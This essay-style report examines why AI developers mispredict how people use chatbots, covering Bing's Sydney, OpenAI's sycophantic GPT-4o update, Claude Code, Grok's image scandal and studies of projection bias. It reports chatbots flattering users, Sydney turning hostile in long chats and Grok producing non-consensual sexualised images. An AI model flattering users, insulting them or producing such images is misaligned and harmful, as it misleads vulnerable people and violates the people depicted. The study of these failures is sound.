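Microsoft responded by limiting people to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. In a follow-up post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A random sample of 300 conversations would still have a 95% chance of containing at least one that long. The testers could not draw such a sample before the release, but they could have held long conversations themselves. They might have needed many of them to get a hostile reply, since Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, put the disturbing cases at a handful among many thousands.

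Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. However, Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports that Microsoft had been testing an earlier chatbot, Sydney, in India since late 2020. In November 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and written the words in Mollman's title. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic. If they were, Microsoft had a warning more than two months before the launch, but the people planning the launch may never have seen it.

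Mehdi told NPR that the company "didn't quite predict" that people would use the technology this way. According to Allyn, he added that the developers themselves had not had hours-long conversations with the chatbot about personal questions. Perhaps they had used it as a search engine and assumed that other people would too.

But this is a reporter's paraphrase, and NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), the written version of the story, says only that Microsoft did not expect such conversations. Even the stronger version describes only what the developers did at work, where people testing a search engine will ask it search questions, though they might use a chatbot differently in their own time. Some of the people who had the long conversations were technology journalists looking for the chatbot's limits, so they weren't typical users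 either.

### The version of GPT-4o that users preferred

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is almost the opposite case, because the staff's own reactions were a better guide than the data on users. OpenAI later wrote that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which probably helped make the model more agreeable.

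*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the replies from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH sounded wrong because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

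Accounts differ on how clearly this team identified the problem. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

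Managers trusted the trial and released HH on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI had not seen how many disturbing conversations were taking place, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. The company had prepared mainly for deliberate misuse, as it had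 with GPT-3.

OpenAI said that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus and that it had seen less of this use a year earlier, so its picture of users may have been out of date. Even an accurate picture of how people used ChatGPT could have been misleading, because a small share of conversations can involve many people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed signs of a potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

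Staff could hardly have estimated such rates from their own experience. If a company's 3,000 employees perfectly resembled its users, we would expect about two to show possible signs of psychosis or mania and four or five to show a heightened attachment, and they might not tell their colleagues. Employees would learn more from the people they know. After Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users, some employees told him about their relatives' and friends' difficulties.

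OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks and decided that problems with a model's personality could block a launch. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announces reminders to take a break during long sessions and describes work with more than 90 physicians on how to evaluate complex conversations.

None of this suggests that staff wrongly assumed users were like them. The testers disliked HH, and managers would have made a better decision if they had given that dislike more weight. The trial measured what users liked, but managers also needed to know whether the replies were good for users. The testers may have noticed the difference because they knew the company's rules discouraged sycophancy, so their advantage could have been expertise rather than ordinary taste.

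### Taking GPT-4o away

OpenAI misjudged GPT-4o's users again in August. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how the company removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT as it introduced GPT-5. OpenAI published no forecast of how users would react, but removing the models immediately implied that it expected few people to need time to adjust.

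Many users were furious about losing GPT-4o. Some had used it for work, and others felt they had lost a friend. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, collected 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August, in which users often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. The Japanese posts mostly expressed loss, while the English ones contained more anger and jokes. These posts show that some users were strongly attached to the model, but not how common this was.

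Within days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and paying subscribers regained access. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that Altman called the launch botched. But Altman also said, in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), that OpenAI had been tracking people's attachment to models for about a year. So the company knew about the attachment, and must have either underestimated its strength or not considered it when planning the withdrawal.

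Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, came closer to admitting a wrong forecast. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the level of passion was remarkable and "recalibrated me a bit". In ChatGPT's early days, Turley talked to users rather than simply assuming they wanted what he wanted. Each gave him a different reason for loving ChatGPT, and he was confused enough to hire a data scientist.

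Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* offers an explanation that involves people judging others by themselves. Its columnist never became attached to a model's personality, and so can understand why AI companies didn't see the problem coming. This is plausible, but the columnist is also projecting, by using their own feelings to guess at those of OpenAI's staff. Some people in the AI scene were attached to models, too. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had retired. The columnist's other explanation is that the industry judges a new model mainly by its test scores. On that view, GPT-5 was simply an upgrade, and a company would see little reason to warn people about an upgrade.

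OpenAI handled the final withdrawal differently, giving users 15 days' notice. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that some subscribers had previously needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas (OpenAI, 2026). Platformer's columnist had recommended several months' notice. According to Fortune (2026), a small group of users begged Altman to keep the model, and Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

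### Holiday plans in a programmer's tool

Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers, who at first used it by typing commands in a terminal, a text-only window for controlling a computer. Users soon gave it other jobs. VentureBeat quotes Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, who listed researching holidays, making slide decks, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive, and controlling an oven. Cherny called these uses "diverse and surprising".

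In January 2026 Anthropic responded with Cowork, which people can use without a terminal. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code's name and coding interface had put off people who don't write software.

Others had expected this. Willison (2026), a software developer, had argued for some time that Claude Code was a general agent disguised as a developer tool, since it could do almost anything a person can do by running commands. He thought it only needed a friendlier interface and a less intimidating name.

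Anthropic was making a tool for programmers, who are used to terminals, so its choice of a terminal is weak evidence that its engineers forgot how strange one looks to everyone else. Many of the unexpected requests also came from developers, the users who most resemble Anthropic's engineers. More projection could have improved this forecast, because an engineer who considered which of their own chores they would like to hand over might well have thought of slide decks.

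Anthropic could learn about the oven from its users because they were already able to use the terminal. Someone who wanted help with a holiday but gave up when they saw a command line would have left no conversation to study. Anthropic could therefore see from the logs that the tool had other uses, but not how many more people would want to use it in those ways.

### A misuse with seven years' warning

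The scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is harder to count as a surprise. Around the turn of 2026, people replied to photographs on Musk's social network X by asking Grok to alter them, for example by putting a woman in a bikini, and Grok publicly posted the results. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, gives a total of about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which about 23,000 probably showed minors.

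xAI published no forecast of this, but its terms already prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented. Somebody at the company had evidently thought of the misuse but, as with the educators' rules against giving answers, that doesn't tell us whether anyone checked that the model would refuse.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that an app for making undressed pictures of women first appeared around 2019, and that governments have been trying to limit such uses of image generators ever since. The company could therefore have predicted that some users would ask for such pictures. The number of requests was harder to predict, since X let people make them by replying to someone else's photograph.

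According to ForkLog (2026), Musk stressed in a post on 14 January that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and refuses to produce anything illegal, though hostile hacking might lead to "unexpected results". He was describing how safeguards might fail and shifting some of the blame to users, but he did not say that the demand had surprised the company.

By then Indonesia had suspended Grok and Malaysia had restricted it. According to DW, X announced the same day that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for all users, including paying ones. X also blocked users from generating new images of this kind in places where they are illegal.

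We don't know what xAI's staff expected, so the case can't show that they assumed users would behave as they themselves would. They may have made a reasonable forecast and released the feature anyway. A company can cause foreseeable harm because it accepts the risk, and better predictions of use would not prevent that harm.

### Two fears about misuse and attachment

OpenAI has also feared some things that turned out to matter less than expected. In May 2024 it demonstrated an advanced voice mode for ChatGPT that sighed, paused for breath and sounded flirtatious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside red-teamers who tried it early thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI worried that the voice would affect users' emotional well-being.

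OpenAI researchers worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study whether speaking to ChatGPT affected people differently from typing. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. To their surprise, voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, whether they typed or spoke. This pattern alone doesn't show whether heavy use harmed them or whether people who were already lonely used it more.

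A forecast based on the testers' own feelings would have been wrong here, though it would have been right in April 2025. The red-teamers said they missed the voice, but they were a small group trying something new. OpenAI checked their reaction against a much larger group before drawing a conclusion about users.

The old fear of political disinformation is harder to evaluate. It evidently made up less of the GPT-3 misuse that OpenAI caught than the company had assumed when designing its safeguards. But of the seven named operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), four were covert influence operations, two were scams, and one gathered information about people in the United States. OpenAI chose these cases to illustrate threats, so they don't show how common each kind is.

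The report suggests that AI-written text matters less to these campaigns than people might fear. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. Much of the difference seems to have come from how popular the posting accounts were. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, as part of an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

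### Correct forecasts rarely make the news

We know about these cases because a company or a journalist thought them worth writing about. Companies rarely report that people used a chatbot as expected, such as to write emails. Suppose a company makes 200 predictions before a release, gets 190 right, and later publishes four of its ten mistakes. A reader who saw only those four would see an error rate of 100%, when the true rate was 5%.

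In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human ever had. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later described this to the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries as new behaviour that the company had not seen before.

But OpenAI employees had discussed similar risks five years earlier. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with the friends they created. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Colleagues argued about the risks in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that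 some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Krueger and Steven Adler, another employee who remembers the Replika episode, were among the eight people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 post about GPT-3. The post covers medical spam and racist role-play but mentions neither AI companions nor emotional dependence. A public list of surprises can therefore be a poor guide to what individual employees expected. A company may not have a single forecast if its policy researchers predicted a harm that its product managers did not.

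Companies also have reasons to sound surprised. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths, and a company facing such lawsuits would usually rather be seen to have missed a danger than to have known about it and carried on. Pleasant surprises can also be good advertising. Right after listing the unexpected uses of Claude Code, Cherny attributed them to Anthropic having the best agent and the best model.

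The missing forecasts make it especially hard to find out why predictions fail. Suppose the health team bases 60 predictions on its members' own habits and 40 on other evidence, and one in ten of each kind turns out wrong. If the company accurately reports all ten errors, readers will see that six came from predictions based on members' own habits and may blame that method for most of the errors, even though it failed exactly as often as the other predictions did. If the team had instead based only two of its 100 predictions on members' own habits, and one of those was wrong, the method would account for only one published error despite failing half the time.

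## Is false consensus the cause of these gaps?

False consensus may well explain some of the gaps between developers' forecasts and what users did, but the published evidence doesn't establish it as the cause of any particular gap. Designers sometimes treat themselves as typical users, a habit sociologists have described since the 1990s. But deadlines, managers, borrowed test sets and real changes in how people use a model can all produce the same wrong forecast. Telling these causes apart would require data on each developer's own habits as well as their forecast, and nobody seems to have published both.

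### Designers who take themselves as the user

In *User Representations*, Akrich (1995) uses the term "I-methodology" for designers' habit of relying, often without noticing, on their own interests and skills to predict what users will want and be able to do.

Rommes, in *Gendered User-Representations*, found it at Amsterdam's Digital City, an online service that opened in January 1994 with free email and internet access. The founders wanted everybody to take part, including people who had never learned to use a computer, so they modelled the menus on a town, with a post office for email and a railway station for the wider internet. Later that year, a team of six men and one woman, mostly hackers, added a graphical version that required a colour monitor and a fast modem, which few people had at home. When these designers described their users, they spoke of "everybody" or "other hackers".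 They went ahead even though a survey had found that women considered the old menus easier to use than men did.

In the same period, only 9% of the users were women. The hackers' redesign can't explain this figure, which comes from before it, and a more evenly mixed team had designed the original menus. The hackers were also so busy fixing faults that they could carry out hardly any of the users' suggestions. And they may not have had a false belief about users, because someone who builds what they would enjoy, without asking who else would, hasn't made the kind of estimate that the false consensus effect concerns.

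AcaWiki's *Configuring the User as Everybody*, a summary of a 2004 paper by Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, describes a second Dutch case. New Topia was a virtual city that people visited using a television and a telephone line. A manufacturer of the equipment paid for it, most of its designers were men, and it too was meant to appeal to everyone. Its main users were young single men who had no computer. The designers presumably did have computers, so even here the users were only partly like the people who built the product.

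Later researchers have found the I-methodology too simple. Savolainen and Hyysalo, in *User Representations as a Design Resource*, cite work that identified more than 30 kinds of sources for designers' ideas about users, including regulations, business plans and earlier products. They also followed a maker of industrial machines whose designers could not show a new battery-powered device to outside customers because managers were keeping it secret. The designers instead consulted colleagues who had once worked in the customers' trade, studied older machines, and borrowed ideas from cases for trumpets and biathlon rifles.

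The device got great reviews in its final tests, but colleagues stood in for customers during testing, so the reviews may not show what outsiders thought. Savolainen and Hyysalo distinguish between designers who draw on their professional experience and those who draw on their private lives. Both use themselves as a guide, but a designer who has spent years watching customers work has much better evidence than one who imagines being a customer.

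### What AI practitioners describe in interviews

People who build AI products often start from their own reactions too. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who mostly build products on existing language models. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks". One designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for many characters and scored each reply out of ten on whether it sounded like the character the designer could "hear in my head".

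But 17 of the 19 also collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts in the product's subject. Feedback sometimes showed staff that their own reactions didn't predict those of users. A researcher working on voice controls for cars described sessions in which people thought aloud while using the system. When the model did something only roughly related to the request, the technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted that it had done what they wanted.

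Employees who test their company's product by using it themselves, known as "dogfooding", can also have an expert blind spot. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) calls this the main limitation of dogfooding.

University researchers seem to make few forecasts of any kind. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer scientists in North America, nine of them mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had experienced some, but none routinely looked for them in advance. They lacked a method for doing so and felt pressure to publish quickly.

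Some of these researchers expected little harm because they meant well. One said that "researchers like us" were not trying to create something harmful. This would be projection if the researcher was inferring strangers' intentions from their own, but the researcher may only have meant that the work had a good purpose. Another released a demo and expected few people to play with it, but the public sent it more than a million adversarial examples. The forecast was badly wrong, but the researcher had based it on how few people usually play with research prototypes, not on their own habits.

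Red-teamers often take their idea of harm from other people's work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 people, mostly doctoral students, who had created or reused red-teaming data. Ten had reused existing data, and often the definitions of harm that came with it. People who copy prompts from AdvBench adopt its makers' view of what matters, whatever their own habits are. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, so nobody from another field was there to question that view.

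One team building a test about stigmas did rely on its own judgement. After asking people and reading papers, it kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. This is the clearest example of projection in the interviews, but the team was judging which stigmas are plausible, not predicting how often users will express them.

*Organization Matters* (2025) describes interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, few of whom drew on research about users. One tried to take the user's perspective when thinking up questions, and could easily have projected their own habits onto users. Another had little opportunity to do so, because he received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. If such a test misses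 what users do, the choice of terms is a more likely cause than the tester's habits.

These interviews show that some people rely on projection. They can't show how much it distorts forecasts, because the researchers didn't collect numerical estimates of what users would do to compare with the participants' own habits. The interviews also include few people from the companies that build the largest models.

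### What else could explain a wrong forecast?

Each explanation predicts something different about who makes the error, when it appears, or what the records contain.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| False consensus | Each person's errors lean towards their own habits |
| The use did not exist before the release | Earlier usage logs don't contain it, and outsiders miss it too |
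| Users adapted to the model | The forecast is accurate at first and gets worse over months |
| Tests deliberately targeted rare, severe harms | Staff describe ordinary use correctly when someone asks them |
| Managers overruled staff, or time ran out | Staff wrote warnings, or thought of tests that they never ran |
| The surprise only looks foreseeable now | People who see only the earlier evidence don't predict it either |
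| Staff share a picture of the normal user | Colleagues make the same errors whatever their own habits |

Few of the surprises involved an entirely new use. People sold fake cures long before GPT-3, and Replika's users were falling in love with chatbots in 2020. Novelty better explains the surprise over Claude Code, since most people had never had an agent that could do chores by running commands on their computer. But Willison, who was outside Anthropic, recognised its wider uses before the company released Cowork. In other cases, such as Grok's altered photographs, only the amount of use may be new.

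Adaptation takes time, so it can't explain problems that appeared within days. Bing's strange conversations came in the first week of its preview, and users complained about GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend. Adaptation fits the slower changes better, such as the growing share of personal requests to ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short trial can't show how a year of replies that people like will affect them. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was common.

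Much of the gap between red-team prompts and ordinary questions comes from choosing to test for rare harms. One red-teamer in the 2026 interviews devoted most of a test to requests for illegal advice because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. That person was ranking harms by severity and may have known which was more common. A deliberate focus on severe harms can't fully explain OpenAI's surprise over GPT-3, because the company reported that it had not anticipated some of the misuse at all. The educators on Playlab did the opposite, testing ordinary use thoroughly but neglecting attacks.

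Direct evidence shows that staff sometimes see a problem and can't act on it. OpenAI employees wrote memos about the risks of AI companions years before the company described users' attachment as new. In *Organization Matters*, a red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that the defending team should win because this would avoid trouble later. In another case, testers found a way to pause a weather-prediction system's sensors, and managers then ordered them to stop attacking it. Better predictions by staff would not have helped in that case, because the testers had already found the fault.

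Time pressure is harder to separate from false consensus, because people in a hurry may test whatever comes to mind first, which could well be their own way of using the product. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) likewise traces biased AI systems to both exclusionary design assumptions and pressure for speed, though it draws on only nine interviews.

Hindsight can make any of these failures look more avoidable than it was. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) points out that harms nobody has seen before are hard to foresee, even when they later seem obvious. Suppose a company's staff write down 200 worries before a release and five come true. Those five would look prophetic afterward, but a manager who read all 200 beforehand might have had no way to pick them out.

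The Replika memos are stronger evidence than most, because employees had already seen users become attached to a real product. The complaint about Sydney in November 2022 is weaker evidence. We know it mattered because of what Bing did later, but at the time it may have looked like one odd post on a support forum. A fair test would be to give outsiders who don't know the outcome everything Microsoft had on file before the launch, and ask them to predict what would go wrong.

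The GPT-4o update of April 2025 counts against a simple false-consensus explanation. Testers disliked the update, but managers approved it to prioritise engagement, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If the managers had assumed that users would share the testers' dislike, they would probably have held it back. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' impressions.

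OpenAI made other forecasts that spring, though, and some could still have involved projection. Staff who never asked ChatGPT about their marriages might have underestimated how many people did. This is only a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published how its staff used ChatGPT at home.

Among the companies' surprises, Bing is the best candidate for false consensus. But its developers might have forecast short conversations because Bing was a search engine, then kept their own conversations short because of that forecast. In that case, their own use would not have caused the forecast.

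### Two developers with the same forecast

An invented example shows how a researcher could check for false consensus, and how the check could mislead. Before a release, a developer called Dana forecasts the percentage of users who will use a chatbot for each of five purposes in a given week. Dana uses it only for coding and writing. Her colleague Lee forecasts the same percentages, but uses it for writing, health questions and images.

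| Purpose | Forecast | Actual | Error in points | Dana uses it | Lee uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 20% | +40 | Yes | No |
| Writing | 55% | 50% | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Health questions | 20% | 35% | −15 | No | Yes |
| Companionship | 5% | 10% | −5 | No | No |
| Images | 25% | 40% | −15 | No | Yes |

Dana's forecasts are too high by 22.5 points on average for the purposes she uses, and too low by about 12 for the others. Krueger and Clement's measure is the correlation between her habits (u, which is 1 or 0) and the errors (e):

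r = Σ(u − ū)(e − ē) ÷ √[Σ(u − ū)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

Here ū and ē are the averages over the five purposes. For Dana, ū is 0.4 and ē is 2, so r is 41 ÷ √(1.2 × 2,080), or about 0.82. For Lee, the numerator is −31 and the denominator is the same as Dana's, so r is about −0.62.

Dana and Lee both forecast that 60% of users would use the chatbot for coding, although Dana uses it that way and Lee never does. Their forecasts therefore show no false consensus effect, and their scores differ only because their own habits differ. If the company had asked only Dana, her score of 0.82 would have looked like strong evidence that she had judged users by her own habits.

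Two people are unlikely to arrive independently at the same five numbers, so the forecasts probably have a common cause. Dana and Lee may have read the same report on last year's users, worked with the same test sets, or listened to the same manager describe a typical customer. Any of these could have led them both to believe that a normal user mostly writes code. Telling Lee to stop assuming that other people are like him would not correct that belief.

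The shared picture could still have started as projection. Suppose 90% of the team use the chatbot for coding, 70% for writing, 20% for health questions, 30% for images and nobody for companionship. The errors in the forecast correlate with these percentages at about 0.82, as they do with Dana's own habits. The programmers may have described users who resembled themselves until everyone on the team, including Lee, expected such users. A researcher who looked only at individuals would miss this, since Dana's and Lee's scores average 0.10. Detecting it would require comparing several teams with different habits to see whether each team's forecast erred towards that team's own habits.

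Five purposes are also too few to rule out coincidence. There are ten ways to pick two purposes from five, and one of those pairs gives a score of 0.82 with this forecast. So Dana would have a one-in-ten chance of scoring that high even if her habits had nothing to do with her errors.

### A study that could settle the matter

A company could run a much better test before its next release. It would ask staff to estimate, privately and without discussing it, what percentage of users will do each of 40 things in a given week, and pay them for accuracy. It would also record which of the 40 things the staff do themselves, at home or at work. It would then seal the estimates and compare them with the usage logs after the release.

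With 40 items, chance alone would typically move one person's correlation by about 0.16 in either direction, as much as the average correlation Krueger and Clement found among their students. The company would therefore need dozens of participants. With 30 people whose errors were independent, chance would typically move the average by about 0.03. Colleagues' errors aren't independent, so the study would need several teams, preferably at more than one company.

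The same study could test most of the rival explanations. Sealing the estimates would prevent staff from revising them in hindsight. Staff could compare the estimates with the logs after one week and again after six months to see whether the errors grew as users adapted. The company could also give outsiders with different habits the same information about users that its staff had. If the outsiders made the same errors, the information would be a more likely cause than the staff's habits. A record of which tests were planned, who rejected any of them, and why would show whether a missing test came from a wrong forecast, a choice to focus on severe harms, or a manager's decision.

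A correlation would still leave some doubt about cause, because people who use a chatbot for health questions may also know more about others who do. The company could reduce this doubt with an experiment, randomly assigning some staff to use an unfamiliar feature for two weeks and others to spend the same time reading a volunteer's conversations with it. Both groups would learn what the feature does and see one person use it. If the staff who used the feature then gave higher and less accurate estimates than the others of how many people would use it, they would be giving their own behaviour too much weight.

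No published study appears to have measured false consensus in AI developers' predictions of how their models will be used. *People will agree what I think* (2024) looks for the effect in language models, not in the people who build them. Hoch came closer by measuring excessive projection in business students who were predicting consumers' attitudes, but those students weren't forecasting the use of a product they had built.

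AI companies already have much of what they would need to test for false consensus, including usage logs and staff who use the models every day. If Anthropic had also asked the staff in its August 2026 survey to guess how the public would answer, it could have calculated Krueger and Clement's score for each employee surveyed.

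## Does warning people about the bias, or asking them to imagine the user, help?

Warning students about the false consensus effect did not measurably reduce it, and asking marketing managers to imagine their customers made them project their own preferences onto those customers more. Managers did better when they set aside a firm preference, but trying to ignore a vague one backfired. Companies can also use software that suggests possible harms, recruit testers who differ from the developers, or ask developers about people they know. These methods can reveal uses a team has overlooked, but they help less in estimating how common each use will be.

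### Warnings and corrections

Krueger and Clement tried two remedies on their 122 students, who estimated what percentage of people would agree with each of 40 statements. Some students first read a warning that people usually guess too high for statements they agree with and too low for the rest. Others saw the true percentage after every guess. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

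| Remedy | Excess projection | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | .12 | 22.4 |
| Warning | .15 | 22.5 |
| True figures | .16 | 18.3 |
| Both | .22 | 19.3 |

Excess projection is again the correlation between students' own answers and their errors. The differences between the groups could easily be chance, and with only about 30 students in each group, the study might have missed a slight benefit. But the two groups that read the warning showed more excess projection on average than the two that didn't, so the warning is unlikely to have reduced the bias by much.

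Seeing the true figures did make the students' guesses more accurate, by three or four points. The students learned that their guesses were too extreme and moved them towards the middle, which can leave the correlation unchanged. Suppose a developer overestimates every use she shares by 20 points and underestimates every other use by 20. If she becomes more cautious, both errors might shrink to 10 points, but the correlation between whether she shares a use and how much she overestimates it would still be exactly 1. A company that scored its staff only by this correlation would miss the improvement.

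People seem to find the bias easier to see in others. In a second experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and guessed what percentage of people would agree. Those who agreed guessed 66% on average, and those who disagreed guessed 45%. Each student then saw on a computer what another student had supposedly answered, and estimated what that person would have guessed. They expected someone who agreed to guess 66% and someone who disagreed to guess 48%, almost the same gap as in their own guesses.

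The students could then revise their own estimates, but they hardly changed them. Students who agreed and had seen someone else disagree knew of one answer on each side, as did students who disagreed and had seen someone else agree. Both groups should have given about the same estimate, but the first guessed 59% and the second 47%. Overall, students' own answers made a difference of 21 points to their final estimates, and the other person's answer less than 10.

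In the sandwich-board experiment, the gap between the estimates of students who would have worn the sign and those who would have refused was about 20 points when they judged how many others would agree. Imagining twenty people who had all agreed reduced the gap only to 15.

Krueger and Clement called the bias "ineradicable" in their paper's title. They suspected that people automatically assume most others are like themselves, before any statistical reasoning, so explaining the statistics would do little good. But they did not pay students for accuracy. Engelmann and Strobel did, and their students in Bonn gave their own choice less weight than other people's choices when those were plainly visible. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the money mattered. Still, a company could try paying its forecasters for accuracy, which would cost little.

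### Imagining the customer

A popular alternative is to think like a user. B&T's *Why Marketers Who ‘Get Into The Mind Of Customers’ Are Doomed* describes a study in which marketing managers projected their own preferences onto customers more when they put themselves in the customer's shoes, although three-quarters of the participants were convinced they would do so less.

In *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences* (2015), Hattula, Herzog and colleagues report four experiments with 480 experienced marketing managers, covering product development, communication, pricing and celebrity endorsements. According to Hattula's description on Imperial College's website, managers first gave their own opinion of, for example, a product or an advertising campaign. Half of them then described a typical consumer and imagined that person's thoughts and reactions.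 Afterwards, all the managers predicted what consumers would want. Those who had imagined a consumer projected their own preferences onto consumers more than the others did.

Hattula's explanation is that marketers are consumers too. They go to shopping centres and cinemas themselves, so telling them to think like a consumer reminds them of what they like there. Something similar could happen on the invented health team. A doctor writing test questions may think of her patients, who ramble and forget things. If her manager tells her to imagine being a patient, she may instead remember the last time she was ill, when she gave her doctor a neat list of symptoms and medicines.

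In two of the experiments, the managers also had market research on what typical consumers preferred, and the more they empathised, the less they relied on it. Developers who have just imagined their users could likewise be less inclined to believe a report on what users do.

Hoch's study showed that more projection doesn't always reduce accuracy. Imagining the customer should reduce accuracy most where managers and customers differ, as they presumably do for most things executives don't buy.

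Hattula and colleagues also found that managers projected their own preferences less when explicitly told to keep them out of the exercise. Hattula and a 2015 press release, *Predicting consumer preferences?*, both attribute the improvement to making managers aware of the problem.

The instruction to the managers may have worked when the warning to the 122 students didn't because it specified what to leave out, while the warning described the bias and asked the students to be accurate. The managers had also just done an exercise that increased their projection, and the instruction may only have undone that increase. If so, it would do less for a developer who hadn't been imagining users.

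### Trying to ignore your own preferences

Herzog, Hattula and Dahl went on to study how marketers deal with the bias without instructions. They published this work in 2021 and summarised it in a 2022 research report from Baylor University's Keller Center. They first surveyed 100 marketing executives, 82 of whom already understood the false consensus effect intuitively. Of those, 71 admitted that it had recently affected them, and 49 said they dealt with it by trying to ignore their own preferences.

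Software companies have the problem too. In *Overcoming Personal Bias in Marketing Management*, an interview with Baucum and Yoo (2022), Herzog and colleagues recall a marketer at a business software company. The sentence she heard most often in discussions of what customers wanted began with "I would want".

Four further studies with 550 marketers tested whether ignoring one's own preferences works. New Neuromarketing's *Could Projecting Your Preferences onto Prospects Make Your Market Prediction Inaccurate?* describes the first. Managers read about a new virtual reality headset, rated how much they liked it, and said how certain they were that they would feel the same in three weeks. They then predicted how target consumers would rate it and reported whether they had tried to suppress their own opinion.

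On average, suppression made no difference, because its effects on two groups of managers cancelled out. Those who were certain of their opinion projected less when they tried to suppress it, and those who were uncertain projected more. The other three studies found the same pattern in other kinds of decision.

A calculation shows why certainty might matter. Suppose customers would rate a new feature 40 out of 100, and a developer who rates it 80 gives her own rating a weight of 0.3. Her prediction is then

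0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52.

If she knows that her own rating is 80 and how much weight she gave it, she can work backwards to the customers' 40:

(52 − 0.3 × 80) ÷ 0.7 = 40.

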